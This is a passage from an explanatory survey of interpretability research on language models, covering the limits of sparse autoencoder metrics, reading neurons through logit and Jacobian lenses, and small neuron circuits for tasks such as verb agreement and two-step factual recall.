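*Line of Sight* (2025) shows how loss recovered can mislead. For a model that answers questions about images, loss recovered was fairly competitive with results for text-only models. When SAE reconstructions replaced the model's activations at the image tokens, accuracy on question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. When they replaced activations at every token, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The paper suggests this was likely because the SAE had been trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions,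 while the benchmarks used more complex multiple-choice questions.

The SAE's training data matters for language models as well. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2 small in which reconstructions from an SAE trained on task data lowered performance by 10%, compared with 40% for one trained on general text. An SAE that lowers performance only slightly on one kind of text may therefore lower it much more on another.

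### What "99.96% of variance explained" leaves out

Explained variance, another common score, measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activations, without running the rest of the model. It can be misleadingly high when one direction accounts for most of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B missed a third of the variance outside one dominant direction, even though it explained 99.96% of the total variance.

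This direction comes from a few unusually large activations that early MLP layers produce and that often depend little on the input. The direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in this model. An SAE that reproduces it almost perfectly but misses 33% of the remaining 0.11% has a total error of only about 0.04%. Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, their standard SAEs left 12–33% of this remaining variance unexplained.

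Their solution is to remove the dominant direction before passing the activations to the SAE and add it back afterwards. This reduced the performance lost to substitution by up to 44%. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 1–5% in the other models they tested, so a large part of the error has some other cause.

Better reconstruction doesn't always mean better predictions. ReSAE's version explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but kept the model's loss lower. McDougall and colleagues found that substituting SAEs consistently hurt performance more on the residual stream than on MLP or attention outputs, although the unexplained variance was similar. They note that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

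### Features that change from one training run to the next

If an SAE discovers the concepts a model uses, training it again from a different random start should produce mostly the same features. Delisle and Tan compared such runs and estimated each feature's importance by how much the loss rose when they ablated it. The highest-ranked features were the least likely to reappear. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random features.

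The dominant direction explains much of this. To reconstruct (10, 0), an SAE can add the contributions (5, 1) and (5, −1), but (5, 3) and (5, −3) work equally well. TopK favours neither pair, so different runs learn different features. Ablating one feature of the second pair also leaves the other's 3 or −3 uncancelled. Delisle and Tan found that, in four models, such uncancelled components accounted for 88–100% of the damage from ablating the top features. The damage is therefore weak evidence of how much the model relies on the concept in a feature's label.

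A penalty on the size of feature values discourages indirect combinations like these. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK in GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that matched between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and the reconstruction hardly changed. Removing the dominant direction also raised the share, to 73–99.5% in the affected models. But only 44–68% of all features matched between runs, so many features still depended on the random start.

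Shabalin and Piotrowski found something similar in transcoders, and their explanation favours neurons. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both runs. Increasing the size from 32,000 features to a million raised the count only from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately.

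In most of the sizes Shabalin and Piotrowski tried, more than half of the features that reappeared closely matched a single neuron. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, features that matched a neuron usually accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers. In TopK transcoders, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as evidence that much of what a transcoder reliably learns was already visible in the neurons. They found far fewer matches in early layers, and their main results don't cover mixture-of-experts models, the design most leading open models use.

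### Splitting, absorption and mixed features

The number of features also affects what each one means. A small SAE may have one feature for cats, while a larger one splits it into separate features for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. The SAE for the one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. These specific features may be useful, but they make it unclear which feature stands for the concept.

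Feature absorption leaves gaps that are harder to notice. Suppose one feature detects words that begin with "e" and another detects the word "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant". But if the elephant feature also carries the information about the first letter, the SAE can use one active feature instead of two, so the general feature stops firing on that word. A feature for politicians could similarly stop firing on the most famous one, and testing it on a few ordinary politicians would not reveal this.

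Some learned features remain polysemantic. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified the 80 most active units in Gemma-2-2B for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the units were shared by all four groups, compared with about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 features and a still lower share in one with 65,000.

These results show an improvement over entries in the model's hidden state, which Fereidouni and colleagues call neurons, but not necessarily over MLP neurons. There is less reason to expect hidden-state entries to have a clear meaning than MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with MLP neurons by testing how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably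 worse when the examples covered the whole range, so learned features still have an advantage at weaker activations.

### Detection and steering compared with simpler tools

On practical tasks, SAEs have often done worse than methods that need less compute. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks and found that they didn't outperform logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with eight transcoders on the same kind of task, and the neurons did as well or better on every model.

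The transcoders were better at detecting particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these, and the neurons still achieved an average AUC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons were probably responding to something that tended to accompany the phrase. The advantage depends on the transcoder. For Qwen 3 4B, the transcoder figure was 21.7% with one training method and 2.6% with another.

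The best-known negative result for steering comes from AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025) on which simple baselines outperformed SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that the features' labels were a large part of the problem. It chose features using labelled datasets instead of descriptions written by a language model, and the same kind of SAE then steered much better, though it was still not fully competitive with asking for the concept in the prompt. Needing labelled data also removes much of the appeal of an SAE, since anyone with such data can train a probe directly.

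Fereidouni and colleagues had more success removing concepts. When they weakened each activation in proportion to how likely it was to come from the target concept, working on SAE features was more precise than working on the hidden state in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant units to zero, working on SAE features was more precise in only 19 of 40. A more readable unit can still carry several concepts, so setting it to zero loses much of the gain in precision.

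SAEs are most useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for. Sharkey and colleagues describe a feature that tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the official labels of a widely used dataset. A probe trained on those labels would probably have missed it. Shabalin and Piotrowski give a smaller example from Gemma 3 4B. When the model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active in one layer, while the transcoder had features specifically for red that combined two to four neurons.

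McDougall and colleagues hope that researchers will use their SAEs to investigate jailbreaks, hallucinations and hidden goals. The text an SAE is trained on limits what researchers can find with it. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had them.

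## Describing a neuron by what it adds to the output

Researchers can read a neuron's output vector directly from the model's weights, without using any text. They do need text to train a sparse autoencoder or to find the passages that activate a neuron most, and the choice of text affects the result. The output vector is fixed after training, so whatever makes the neuron fire, it can only add a larger or smaller amount of that vector to the residual stream, or subtract it. A neuron may therefore fire on passages that seem unrelated and still do the same thing each time.

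SwiGLU neurons are especially likely to look incoherent when judged by their inputs. The gate and up values can each be positive or negative, and Gerstner and Schütze point out that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. But the neuron can only add its output vector w to the residual stream or subtract it, so two different kinds of input can lead to the same output.

The neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" is number 2,760 in layer 28. According to Shone and Dunlap, its activation is always negative when its gate is open, so its strong effects all come from subtracting w:

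| Gate value | Up value | Effect of the John neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Subtracts w, which promotes "John" |
| Positive | Positive | Doesn't occur |
| Negative | Positive | Subtracts a small amount of w |
| Negative | Negative | Adds a small amount of w |

The effects in the last two rows are small because SiLU never falls below −0.28.

### Turning an output vector into words

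A list of several thousand numbers is hard for a person to interpret, so researchers translate it into the model's vocabulary. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token, to give every token a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

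The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier point in the model. For a neuron, it gives

change in a token's score = activation × (the token's row · w)

This formula leaves out a rescaling that the model applies just before the last step. The table shows how it might work for the John neuron, with invented numbers:

| Token | Token's row · w | Change at an activation of −4 | Change at an activation of +0.2 |
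|---|---|---|---|
| John | −0.5 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Peter | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.02 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Susan | 0.3 | −1.2 | +0.06 |

At an activation of −4, the neuron makes "John" about 7.4 (e²) times more likely relative to "the". A researcher who assumed that the neuron adds w would read the list in reverse order and conclude that the neuron promotes "Susan".

Even a random vector has a highest-scoring token. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and if their scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be about 4.3 standard deviations above the average by chance. A top token is therefore only informative if its score is well above this. The evidence is stronger if the next few tokens are related to it.

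### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens works best near the end of a model. For a neuron in an earlier layer, it leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output.

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. The token "Paul" has the row (1, 0) and "John" has the row (0, 1). An early neuron adds (1, 0), so the logit lens gives "Paul" a score of 1 and "John" a score of 0. If a later layer then adds 3 times the first entry to the second, the stream ends up with (1, 3), and the neuron has promoted "John" three times as strongly as "Paul".

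The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes the later layers into account. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when someone slightly changes each input. In the two-entry example, its rows are (1, 0) and (3, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 3). For a real model, the researchers calculate

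J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at position t′, which is t or later. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. For a stream of 768 entries, J_ℓ is a 768 × 768 table containing 589,824 numbers.

To read an activation h as words, the researchers calculate

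lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix. To read a neuron, they can put its output vector in place of h, with the sign reversed if the neuron subtracts it.

The logit lens is closely related. The final stream equals the stream at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add, so at a single position

∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ = I + ∂(later additions) / ∂h_ℓ

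I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The logit lens keeps only I, while the J-lens also includes the average response of the later layers and the effects on later words.

Averaging over many prompts separates what a vector generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five after being told to "introspect deeply", the J-lens gave intermediate-layer words such as "thoughts", "consciousness" and "halfway", the last of which was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

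An average can also hide real effects. If a vector makes "John" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average is zero. The Jacobian also describes the effects of very small changes, whereas a strongly active neuron may change the stream a lot. Hewitt's trained vectors had different effects at different strengths, which shows that such an approximation can fail.

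Anthropic published invited commentaries on the paper by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One, by Neel Nanda, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### The J++ lens

Some token positions produce very noisy Jacobians, but the original J-lens weights all positions equally. Suppose a small push towards "John" has an effect of 1 at 90 positions and −20 at ten noisy ones. The average effect is (90 − 200) / 100, or −1.1, so the lens would wrongly indicate that the push makes "John" less likely.

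Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. They group similar activations at each layer, calculate a separate Jacobian for each group and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor results. In the example, discarding the noisy group would restore the correct value of 1.

The J++ lens also traces effects backwards through the layers using a different rule, taken from an earlier variant called the R-lens, and filters out words that appear for no good reason. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. Anthropic asks readers to treat results in these updates as preliminary.

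Because the J++ lens still produces one table per layer, researchers can use it wherever they used the J-lens, but it gives a neuron's output vector the same reading in every context. It can remove noise from the average, but it can't show that later layers use the same vector differently in different passages.

### How often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to revisit three objections to studying neurons: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept changes between layers, and that facts depend on many neurons at once. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the output, then tested the resulting interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

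In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can respond to inputs that look unrelated and still contribute only one concept. For example, the John neuron promotes "John" for both the Gospel writer and the password cracker.

The architecture does not guarantee a low rate of mixed outputs. Suppose one neuron adds "John" plus "bread" and another adds "John" minus "bread". When both fire equally, the "bread" parts cancel and only "John" remains. A network could therefore produce clear answers from neurons that each mix unrelated concepts. Under superposition, researchers would expect many such neurons. The rarity of mixed outputs is evidence that the models studied mostly don't work this way, at least for concepts that the J-lens can detect.

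If a neuron promotes "John" when it subtracts its output vector and an unrelated word when it adds that vector, it never promotes both at once. Cammarata similarly counts the two signs as separate poles in the audit. Labeling the whole neuron would still take two labels.

The figure is also a share of cases, so it can't be converted into a number of mixed neurons without knowing how often each neuron appeared in the sample. Even a low rate could mean many mixed neurons in a single prediction. By inneratom-ai's count, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 14,000 neurons on each token. If 1% of them made mixed contributions, there would be about 140 mixed neurons at every token.

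### The same meaning in different layers

Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 has no special connection to neuron 2,760 in layer 27, because each layer has its own neurons and training can assign them any functions. Comparing neurons across layers might therefore seem to require a separate translation for each layer.

The residual stream may provide a solution, because every neuron adds its output to the same stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A researcher can test this by taking the vector that a neuron adds at layer 12, adding it at layer 20 instead, and checking whether it still promotes the same words.

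In the two-entry example, the vector (1, 0) would fail this test. Before the later layer, it mainly promotes "John". After that layer, nothing converts it, so it promotes only "Paul". Shone and Dunlap's result suggests that changes this large are uncommon in most layers.

This can be reconciled with the logit lens's unreadable results in earlier layers, which were the reason for inventing the J-lens. Later layers may add to a vector's effects without replacing its main meaning. The logit lens would then miss the additions, but moving the vector a few layers would still produce much the same behaviour.

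*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that J-lens readings are noisy and largely meaningless in roughly the first third of a model. In the final layers, the readings shift from abstract concepts to the word the model is about to produce. A shared meaning "across most layers" is therefore easiest to confirm in the middle layers.

If the result holds more widely, it makes searching for a concept much simpler. A researcher looking for politics neurons could compare output vectors from many layers with a single direction for "senator" or "election", and treat neurons whose vectors point in a similar direction as candidates. Activation-based searches can't make this comparison, because a neuron's activation is a single number with no direction in the residual stream.

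### Facts that depend on many neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls the fact through several interpretable paths.

Changing one neuron often has no visible effect, even though the neuron can have a clear meaning. Suppose "John" leads the next most likely answer by 3 points, and ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score for "John". Switching off one neuron reduces the lead to 2.5, so the answer stays the same. Switching off six produces a tie, so it takes seven to change the answer.

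This may be why Huang and colleagues saw so little change when they swapped single neurons' activations. A neuron can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. For the same reason, researchers should measure how much the correct token's score changes, not only whether the answer changes.

However, "related" is a broad term. For the question about the fourth Gospel, neurons for John, apostles, the Bible and ancient Greek could all count as related. So would many of the neurons active on the prompt, probably, whether or not they help to recall the answer. A stronger test would compare neurons that affect the answer with neurons that are equally active on the same prompt but have little effect on it. Raters who don't know which group each neuron belongs to would judge how closely it relates to the fact. If both groups scored the same, relatedness would be weak evidence about how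 the model recalls facts.

Readable neurons also don't make a fact easy to remove. Someone who wanted the model to forget who wrote the fourth Gospel could switch off the John neuron along with others, but this would make the model less likely to name the password cracker correctly.

### Whether one word is one concept

The John neuron adds the same word for two different things, a Gospel writer and a computer program. Shone and Dunlap treat this as one output used for two facts. Another reader could reasonably say that the neuron handles two concepts that happen to share a name.

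*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that disagreements like this arise because researchers use several criteria for a single meaning, and the same unit can meet one and fail another. The paper lists five criteria, which give different answers for the John neuron:

| Criterion | Does the John neuron meet it? |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Not if inputs are grouped by topic, but perhaps if they are grouped by the next word |
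| It reliably detects one concept | Two prompts aren't enough to tell |
| A short description covers its behaviour | "Promotes John" covers both prompts |
| It plays one causal role | Yes if the role is to promote a name, no if it is to recall one particular fact |
| It can't be split into smaller parts | Unclear, since the two prompts may activate it through different earlier neurons |

The neuron seems to represent the name "John" rather than the Gospel writer or the program. It adds the same vector for both, and only the amount can differ, so later layers must distinguish them mainly by using other information in the residual stream.

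Researchers could test this interpretation with other languages. If the neuron also promotes "Juan" and "Johannes" in Spanish and German passages about people called John, it represents something more general than a string of letters. If it promotes only "John", "john" and "JOHN", it may just help produce the word. The second possibility is plausible because the neuron is in layer 28 of 32, and late layers are increasingly focused on predicting the next word.

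Words with several meanings would also be a useful check on the 1% figure. A neuron that promotes "Jordan" in passages about the Middle East and in passages about basketball may serve two concepts, but it would count as clean if judged only by the word it adds. Raters could look at the passages as well as the words, and report how the rate of mixed neurons changes when each meaning of a word counts separately.

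### Effects that have no word

The standard J-lens can only give readings in single tokens. The name of the program "John the Ripper" takes several tokens, so the lens has no entry for it. The J-lens's developers describe extensions for longer phrases, but the limitation is common among lenses. According to mischief's *the logit lens zoo* (2026), a lens usually outputs a distribution over tokens, though some versions produce longer sequences.

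Longer phrases wouldn't solve the problem completely, because a model tracks some things that have no natural name in its vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the examples of a word's part of speech and the number of characters in a line of text. A neuron that adds one to the character count could be essential for formatting a table, but its top tokens might look random. A researcher could probably learn more about what it does from its inputs.

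The unreadable part of a model's activity is also large. The J-lens paper uses the name "J-space" for the part that the lens can express as a combination of a few words, and finds that most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still understand its input and write fluently, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. Much of ordinary language processing therefore seems to depend on activity that the lens doesn't translate into words.

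This limits what we can conclude from the 1% figure. Suppose a neuron's output vector has a length of 1, and a part of it with a length of 0.5 clearly promotes "John". The rest is unrelated and at right angles to that part, so it has a length of about 0.87 and accounts for 75% of the vector's squared length. If the unrelated part's effect is spread thinly over thousands of tokens, the lens will still give "John" as the top word. The neuron would seem to contribute one concept, even if the rest of its output controlled something important.

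Describing a neuron by what it adds to the output also fails to capture different uses of the same vector. Even if a neuron always adds the same vector, one later circuit might use it in passages about travel and another in passages about weather. The neuron would then have more than one of the modes that Tigges and colleagues describe.

An ablation test could show how much a neuron's description leaves out. A researcher would first switch off the neuron completely and measure the rise in loss, then restore it and remove only the part of its output that promotes the words in the description. If complete ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and removing the named part raised it by 0.009, the description would cover most of the neuron's effect on the loss. If removing the named part raised it by only 0.002, the neuron would have an important function that the description misses.

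## Tracing how neurons work together, and how few of them matter

The John neuron adds the same vector for a Gospel writer and a password cracker, so it can't explain by itself how the model gets either answer right. Researchers also need to know which neurons act together. A circuit is a small set of connected units that accounts for one behaviour. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) built circuits from SAE features and tested them on subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues reused this test to see whether ordinary neurons would do as well.

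### Scoring every neuron

The test uses pairs of unfinished sentences that need different forms of the same verb. There are four kinds:

| Sentence | Next word | Counterpart | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
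| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and another 40 to test it. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose an output to explain. Here it is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, such as "are" minus "is".
2. Run both sentences and record how much each neuron's activation differs between them.
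3. Multiply this difference by the gradient, which is how much the output changes for each unit of change in the activation. Average the result over the 300 pairs.
4. Keep the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activation over a dataset. This is called mean ablation.

Suppose a neuron activates at 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and its gradient is 0.1. Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.1 = 0.15, so it accounts for roughly 0.15 of the preference for "are". A neuron that fires strongly but equally on both phrases scores zero.

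An ordinary gradient is only accurate for tiny changes, and an activation may differ a lot between two sentences. Arora and colleagues therefore calculate the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that behaves linearly around the sentence in question. This method, relevance patching or RelP, holds three things constant at the values they have on that sentence:

- the number that the model divides by when it rescales the residual stream
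- the factor σ(z) in SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
- the attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from earlier ones

For example, σ(2) is 0.88, so at a gate value of 2 the copy treats SiLU as multiplication by 0.88.

The copy still multiplies the gate and up values together, which would count their effect twice. With a gate value of 2 and an up value of 1.5, the activation is 2.64. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 2.64 for the gate and 2.64 for the up value, or 5.28 in total. RelP halves both gradients, so each value gets 1.32 and the total is 2.64. The scores then have the same total in every layer. Arora and colleagues use the simplified copy only for scoring, and test the circuits on the original model.

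### Faithfulness and completeness

A good circuit should produce the behaviour when it is all that remains, and the behaviour should disappear without it. If m is the average logit difference, the two measures are

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

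A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives 0.6, the completeness is (0.6 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or 0.03.

Researchers need both numbers because a network may have backups. If a second group of neurons can also produce the right verb, a circuit without that group may be highly faithful, but ablating the circuit will barely hurt performance. The resulting high completeness score would indicate that the circuit is missing neurons.

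### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect scores on both measures with about 200 neurons, roughly 0.04% of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

With 458,752 units to rank, some neurons would be expected to have a large effect on the verb. It is better evidence that so few neurons were nearly sufficient, and that circuits built from the entries of the MLP output had to be about 100 times larger on the same test. Circuits built from SAE features were about the same size as those built from neurons.

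The scoring method mattered for that last result. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, and found that neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. RelP eliminated this difference and needed only one backward pass instead of ten. The SAEs came from a single public collection, so better SAEs might do better, but tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

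The near-perfect scores don't show that the model could run on 200 neurons without losing capability, because the logit difference compares only two words. If ablation lowered the logits of "are" and "is" by 10 each, the difference would stay the same and the circuit would count as perfectly faithful, although the model might then continue the sentence with neither word. The test also covers only verb agreement, in sentences built from four templates.

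Templates also make the search easier because every sentence has a counterpart that differs in one respect, which most real text lacks. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the search using only the original sentences, comparing each activation with zero. Neurons still gave considerably smaller circuits than the other units tested.

The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections, too many for anyone to read in a diagram, to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

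The neuron circuits also leave out attention. In "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to carry the information that the subject is plural from "secretaries" to the end of the phrase, past another plural noun. Attention moves this information, but it runs as usual without being included in the circuit. RelP also holds the attention pattern constant, so the scores ignore any effect a neuron has on which tokens the model attends to. A circuit of 200 neurons may therefore show where the model represents grammatical number and how it chooses the verb, but not how the information gets from one place to the other.

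### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The verb test has a single step. To study reasoning with an intermediate step, Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question doesn't mention Texas, so the model may have to identify the state before it can answer "Austin." Anthropic researchers had earlier used a cross-layer transcoder to find such a step in a different model.

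This time the output to explain was the sum of the five highest logits, and a neuron qualified if it accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons qualified. The researchers then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions from the set by Choi and colleagues, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
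| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word "state" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | – |
| Say a capital | 4 | Capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The groups match the ones Anthropic found, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers already knew those groups when they chose the 23 neurons, and the other 234 don't appear in the diagram. They also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Some neurons fit their names only loosely. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

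Steering is a more independent check. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's top answer. Steering changed the answer for every group except "state", and the five changes fitted the groups' names. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. The researchers chose one multiplier from this range for each group, so it would be useful to know how often equally influential neurons outside the groups could produce similar changes.

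One neuron, described as responding to the word "is" in passages about state capitals, also had a consistent effect across the 50 questions. By multiplying its activation by a number between 0 and 2, the researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently identified the state but no longer went on to name its capital.

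This is consistent with Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts usually depend on many neurons. This neuron may help with the general step from a state to its capital, while the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas depends on many others. But all 50 questions had the same form, so the neuron may be specific to that wording. Asking for a state's seat of government, or for the capital of a country, would show how general the step is.

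### Groups of neurons that recur across prompts

A circuit for one question or template could be a special case. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses repeatedly. The approach is similar to that of the earlier *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which automatically discovered thousands of behaviours using SAE features rather than neurons.

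The researchers ran ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text through the model. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its gradient and recorded the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard algorithm divided this network of links into tightly linked groups, which they call communities.

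To check that this kind of score finds the right neurons, the researchers compared its results with earlier work, which identified 28 neurons in one layer that add numbers. The network uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The top 40 neurons by score included between 61% and 93% of the known ones, depending on the task.

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured how far an ablation moved the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

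KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is a token's original probability and q is its probability after the ablation. A KL of 0 means the ablation didn't change the predictions. KL has the same units as loss because it is the extra loss the ablated model would have on average if the next token really followed the original predictions.

A community counted as necessary on a prompt if ablating it gave a KL of at least 0.7. It counted as sufficient if the KL stayed at or below 0.2 when the researchers kept the community and ablated nearly everything else in the same MLP layers. They always kept a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts. They also required that ablating the whole set of layers have a large effect, because otherwise any community would count as sufficient.

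One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", ablating the six gave a median KL of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons barely changed most predictions. Ablating all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four others that are nearly always important gave a median KL of only 0.053.

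Other communities handle arithmetic, copying and other grammar:

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Original prediction | With the community ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel after "an" | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential | crucial |
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Copying a name from earlier text | 7 | "should check the" | Delta | location |
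| Addition | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 | 43 |

The multiplication community also helps convert kilometres to miles, so it isn't limited to one way of writing a calculation. This partly addresses the concern about circuits chosen separately for each prompt.

The "an" neurons mostly act as backups for one another. Ablating any one of the six does almost no damage, but ablating several can disrupt the prediction.

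Most predictions remain unexplained. A community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve of the model's 32 layers on 3.3%. Even a prompt that counts as explained is usually explained only in part. The method also considers neurons only at a prompt's last token, so it misses what they do at earlier positions. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining predictions may not depend on small groups of neurons, and that their search may have missed the groups behind others.

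### Removing the weakest activations

A circuit shows how few neurons one behaviour needs, while Tigges and colleagues asked how few a model needs for ordinary text. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose router chooses experts containing 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token. Keeping the 320 strongest activations in each layer and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%.

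The model selects a new set of 320 neurons for every token. A neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so the result doesn't mean an engineer could delete 92.2% of the neurons.

If the original loss were 2.00, a 2.9% rise would have these effects:

| | Original | After removing weak activations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.00 | 2.058 |
| Perplexity | 7.39 | 7.83 |
| Typical probability of the correct token | 13.5% | 12.8% |

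The typical probability is the geometric mean, which is 1 divided by the perplexity. The change is small for a single word, but reasoning is more vulnerable because an answer may depend on a long series of steps. If each of 50 steps is correct 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer, the answer is right about 61% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to about 36%.

Reasoning does seem to have suffered, since Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring it with "double-negative activations", presumably those where the gate and up values are both negative. These activations tend to be small, so a rule that keeps only the strongest will often remove them, even though they can carry meaning, as in the "again" neuron that Gerstner and Schütze studied. A modest rise in average loss is therefore poor evidence that a model reasons as well as before.

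Ranking neurons by activation, or applying a single cutoff to a whole layer, also ignores the length of each neuron's output vector. A neuron with a small activation and a long output vector can add more to the residual stream than one with a larger activation and a short vector. Cammarata is himself wary of applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to trust the range of activations each neuron has learned.

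The 7.8% figure excludes the always-active part of each MLP layer, which the test left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that part, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%, while staying within the same 2.9% rise.

Ordinary models, which have no router, need a larger share. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons on each token to stay within the limit, and the largest needs 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is much higher. inneratom-ai found the same pattern in four families of models:

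| Family | Sizes tested (number of weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
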